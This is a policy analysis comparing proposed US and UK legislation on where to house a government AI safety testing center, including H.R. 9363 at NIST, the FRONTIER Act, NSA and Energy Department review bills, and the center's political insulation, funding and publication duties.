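The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, has made the most progress of the proposed bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced it on June 18 with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. It would establish the US center by statute within NIST and call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish the center or replace its basic duties just by making an announcement.

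The version adopted by the House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), does little to protect the center's director. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the department's under secretary for standards, would have three months to appoint a qualified director. The bill doesn't set a term of office or list grounds for dismissal, so a director could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did.

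The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts the center's 2026 funding at up to $10 million, at most half that amount. An authorization only sets a target, so Congress could provide less each year. The bill would also let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president earns. This limit is in the same subsection as the secretary's general power to hire for the center, so a hostile secretary might claim that it caps the whole staff at 15.

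Under the bill, the director "may" release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but the center doesn't have to publish any test result. This gives the decision to the director rather than the White House, which would have mattered in June 2026, when Trump administration officials reportedly halted the center's model reviews. A director given such an order could legally publish anyway, but the secretary could then dismiss the director.

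The bill gives the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council (NSC) and the president's science office, so NIST and the Commerce Department could no longer keep a warning from the president's staff. But the bill does not stop the same White House offices from sending the director instructions.

The bill is also meant to preserve companies' trust. It gives the center no regulatory power and bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a company shares with the center to regulate the related activity. The center couldn't publish that information without the company's consent. Companies would have less reason to fear that a voluntary test will lead to a fine. But a company could object to an unfavorable report by arguing that it reveals information the company supplied, or share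 evidence of a problem partly to keep regulators from using it.

### What changed in committee

Some of the new text's changes to the U.S. Congress draft of June 16 go beyond the "conforming and technical changes" described in the House Science Committee's summary, *Full Committee Markup*. The new text puts the center's publications through NIST's internal review, as far as the director considers this practicable and appropriate. Such a review could catch scientific mistakes and give the director a respectable reason to resist a politician's edits, but it could also delay an unwelcome report for months.

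The committee also changed how officials decide which models the center examines. The June 16 draft let the under secretary and the director define a covered system. The committee's version requires them to coordinate the definition with the president's science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA, who could then influence the center's research agenda before any testing begins.

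The committee also dropped a duty to publish standards and guidelines and a requirement to consult AI developers first. It added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research.

Obernolte proposed raising the authorization to $100 million a year and removing the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both amendments. He called the lower amount "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about making the bill harder to pass.

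Both versions allow, but don't require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to turn the center into a separate agency within the department or transfer it to an existing one. The study wouldn't have to consider a host outside Commerce. The whole section would expire five years after it became law, and Congress would then have to decide again whether to keep the center. If Trump signed it in December 2026, a different president would be in office when it expired.

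### Separating the testers from the regulator

H.R. 9363 came out of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, compared with a total of $120 million over six years in the committee's bill. As in H.R. 9363, the secretary would appoint the director (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

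The June 4 draft also gave the center a regulatory role. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would certify private auditors and receive their reports on AI companies. The companies would also have to report accidents to the center, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company that voluntarily lent the center an unreleased model would then be giving access to the office that supervised its auditors. NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the effort but warned in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

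Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The regulatory part became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It would give rulemaking to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security instead of the center (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*). The center could then test models without also supervising the industry, though both offices would answer to the secretary of commerce.

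Most of the required assessments would take place outside government. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the under secretary and give it access to their records. If the verifier found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and redacted versions of their yearly audits, so an official couldn't stop publication just by giving an order to a government laboratory.

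Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law (Fathom, 2026). It also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The companies would pay the verifiers, which could compromise the verifiers' independence, so the bill would require congressional auditors to report on that independence each year.

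The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to appoint the under secretary and to decide whether to act on a verifier's warning. Congress would receive every suspension order, but the summary describes no similar notice when a secretary decides against one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the under secretary's office depends on one line in the bill's definitions, even though the office would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, still called the bill a positive step because it recognizes that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight (Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026)).

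Anthropic has proposed a similar system with an extra check. Under its draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

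### Mandatory reviews by a security agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules. Before a model's release, the NSA would review it for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to provide their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

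The main benefit is guaranteed access. A company that disliked the NSA's findings couldn't withdraw from future tests, whereas it can under the center's voluntary agreements. The tests could also draw on the NSA's classified knowledge of cyberattacks.

The bill separates the rule writers from the testers, but companies might see little difference. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, so the testers would in effect decide whether it could go on sale. A company might therefore not tell the testers about its doubts. It is more likely to share them when testing is voluntary, because doing so can't delay a release.

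The bill gives the NSA 30 days for a review and allows one 30-day extension. If the government misses the deadline, the company can deploy the model. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means a government could let a model through without changing any findings, by giving the reviewers too few staff to finish in time.

The NSA isn't well insulated from politics either. It belongs to the Defense Department, and Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without publicly explaining why. Because much of the agency's work is secret, a missing report would be even harder for outsiders to notice than at NIST.

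Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to run the testing program in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory, partly classified program for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and couldn't deploy a model without complying. The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. That would stop a secretary from quietly exempting a favored company's models, although the secretary would still control the tests themselves.

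The Energy Department's laboratories have powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. But the department also promotes nuclear power and other technologies, so its leaders may want to partner with the AI companies that a safety body there would evaluate.

### A larger center with access to the president

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a much bigger center that would stay in the Commerce Department. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and would have 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo also recommends a computing cluster secure enough to resist attacks by foreign governments, because some tests require testers to have a copy of the model.

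Under this plan, the center's director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of NSC committees. These powers are unusual for an official several levels below a cabinet secretary, and they would make it very hard for the Commerce Department to suppress an urgent warning.

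The plan has far fewer provisions for keeping politics out of the center, with no fixed term for the director and no rule on publishing findings. A principal adviser would also help shape the president's AI policy, and could then find it awkward to report that the policy had failed. The memo does recommend outside checks, including a review by congressional auditors after three years and a National Academies study of the center's scientific quality.

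The memo suggests that a foundation linked to NIST could raise additional money if Congress doesn't provide enough. Donations could protect a research program from a hostile budget committee, but if the donors included AI companies or their investors, the center would depend on money from the people whose products it tested.

No bill has adopted the whole plan. H.R. 9363 includes a weaker version of the proposed channel to the White House, but not the funding that would give the center more to report.

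### Independent boards and agencies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that called for an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Most later proposals have been more modest. A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the office in the Commerce Department.

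A recent House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent future ones. It would have no power to regulate, and its findings couldn't make anyone liable. Companies might therefore speak more openly to it than to a regulator.

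The board would have to vote before opening an investigation and would publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would make it harder for one official to steer it away from an embarrassing incident. But the National Transportation Safety Board also began inside a department, and Congress had to separate it after the department tried to interfere. An investigations board would also act only after an incident, so it couldn't replace tests before a model's release.

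A fully independent agency could have its own budget and publish without a department's approval. Opponents can reasonably object that building one would be costly and slow while experienced AI testers are scarce. Giving the agency the power to license models would also recreate the problem of getting companies to trust it.

Fixed terms may also protect an agency's leaders less than Congress intends. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A duty to publish might be more reliable, because it would also bind their replacements.

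### A statutory body in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties. He argued that this would give the institute the independence to act in the interests of British citizens. The government hasn't introduced a bill to do this, and the institute was still part of a ministry when Andy Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

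Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has proposed a different body, an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors. His private member's bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would require ministers to create the Authority. Ministers would still write the regulations that created it, so they would have a lot of influence over its powers and leadership. The bill has not become law, and private members' bills rarely do without government support.

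Kyle's plan would have required Parliament's consent for major changes to the institute and made its staff somewhat more independent of ministers. But unless the law also guaranteed funding, ministers could still weaken the institute by cutting its budget. They might also be less willing to negotiate with the White House for a body they didn't control.

### One finding, four hosts

The possible American hosts are easiest to compare using a hypothetical finding. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model from a large American company can shut down a hospital's computers.

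If testers found a problem in a model before its release, the director at NIST under H.R. 9363 could warn the White House directly and publish, but couldn't delay the release. The company could object to the disclosure of anything it had supplied in confidence. Under the American AI Security Act, testers at the NSA could require changes before deployment if they finished on time, but the public might never learn what the problem was.

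If the testers worked in the White House, the president could hear about a finding the same afternoon and call the company's chief executive. But the officials handling the finding might also be negotiating with that executive about exports or investment, and White House advisers seldom testify before Congress. No current bill would move the center there. The reported plan to transfer three of its senior staff doesn't require a law, so the next president could undo it just as easily.

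An independent agency could publish a warning and explain it to Congress, but only if the law gave it access to unreleased models. Without that legal access, it would depend on AI companies' voluntary cooperation as much as NIST does.

Keeping the center at NIST makes the most sense if voluntary cooperation is the priority, because companies already work with it. The case for the NSA is strongest for a narrow set of classified tests. Congress could use both agencies and make NIST's scientists responsible for general methods and unclassified findings. The center would still be exposed to political pressure unless Congress amended H.R. 9363 to protect the center's director and require publication after a set delay.

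### Prospects in the new Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the surviving pieces of his package for a House vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass it before they lost their majority, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Vedomosti reports that the package would fund the center at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the amount in the original June draft.

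The FRONTIER Act went primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. Disputes over state laws concern placement only indirectly, but they could prevent the whole bill from passing. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, had already called overriding state laws a "non-starter".

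The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees at the start of December. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and, with every member voting, up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A standalone bill that sharply reduced Trump's control of the center would therefore be hard to pass. Adding a publication requirement to the annual funding law might be easier, because the president needs that law too, but Congress would have to renew the requirement every year.

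House committee politics could also get in the way. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it could take over part of their work. The center's placement affects this dispute. The Science Committee oversees NIST, while the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, often meets in secret, so moving the testers to the NSA would change which members of Congress could question them and how much the public would hear.

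| Proposal and host | Control of the head | Money | Publication | Orders from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act: NIST | Open: no fixed term | Partly closed: $20 million a year authorized, not guaranteed | Partly closed: director may publish | Open, despite direct access to the White House |
| FRONTIER Act: Commerce office and private verifiers | Open: secretary appoints the under secretary | Open to industry: developers pay verifiers | Partly closed: developers must publish reports | Open: secretary decides whether to suspend a model |
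| American AI Security Act: NSA | Open: president can replace the NSA's director | Open: too few staff could mean missed deadlines | Open: no known duty to publish | Partly closed: law requires reviews |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: Energy Department | Open: secretary runs the program | Open: depends on the department's budget | Open: some tests are classified | Partly closed: Congress controls the threshold |
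| Federation of American Scientists' plan: Commerce | Open: no fixed term | Partly closed: larger budget over several years | Open: no rule on findings | Partly closed: warnings go directly to the president |
| Independent agency | Partly closed: fixed terms, if courts uphold them | Open: Congress sets the budget | Closed if the law requires publication | Mostly closed |
| Kyle's plan: British arm's-length body | Depends on the statute | Open unless the law guarantees funding | Depends on the statute | Partly closed: more distance from ministers |
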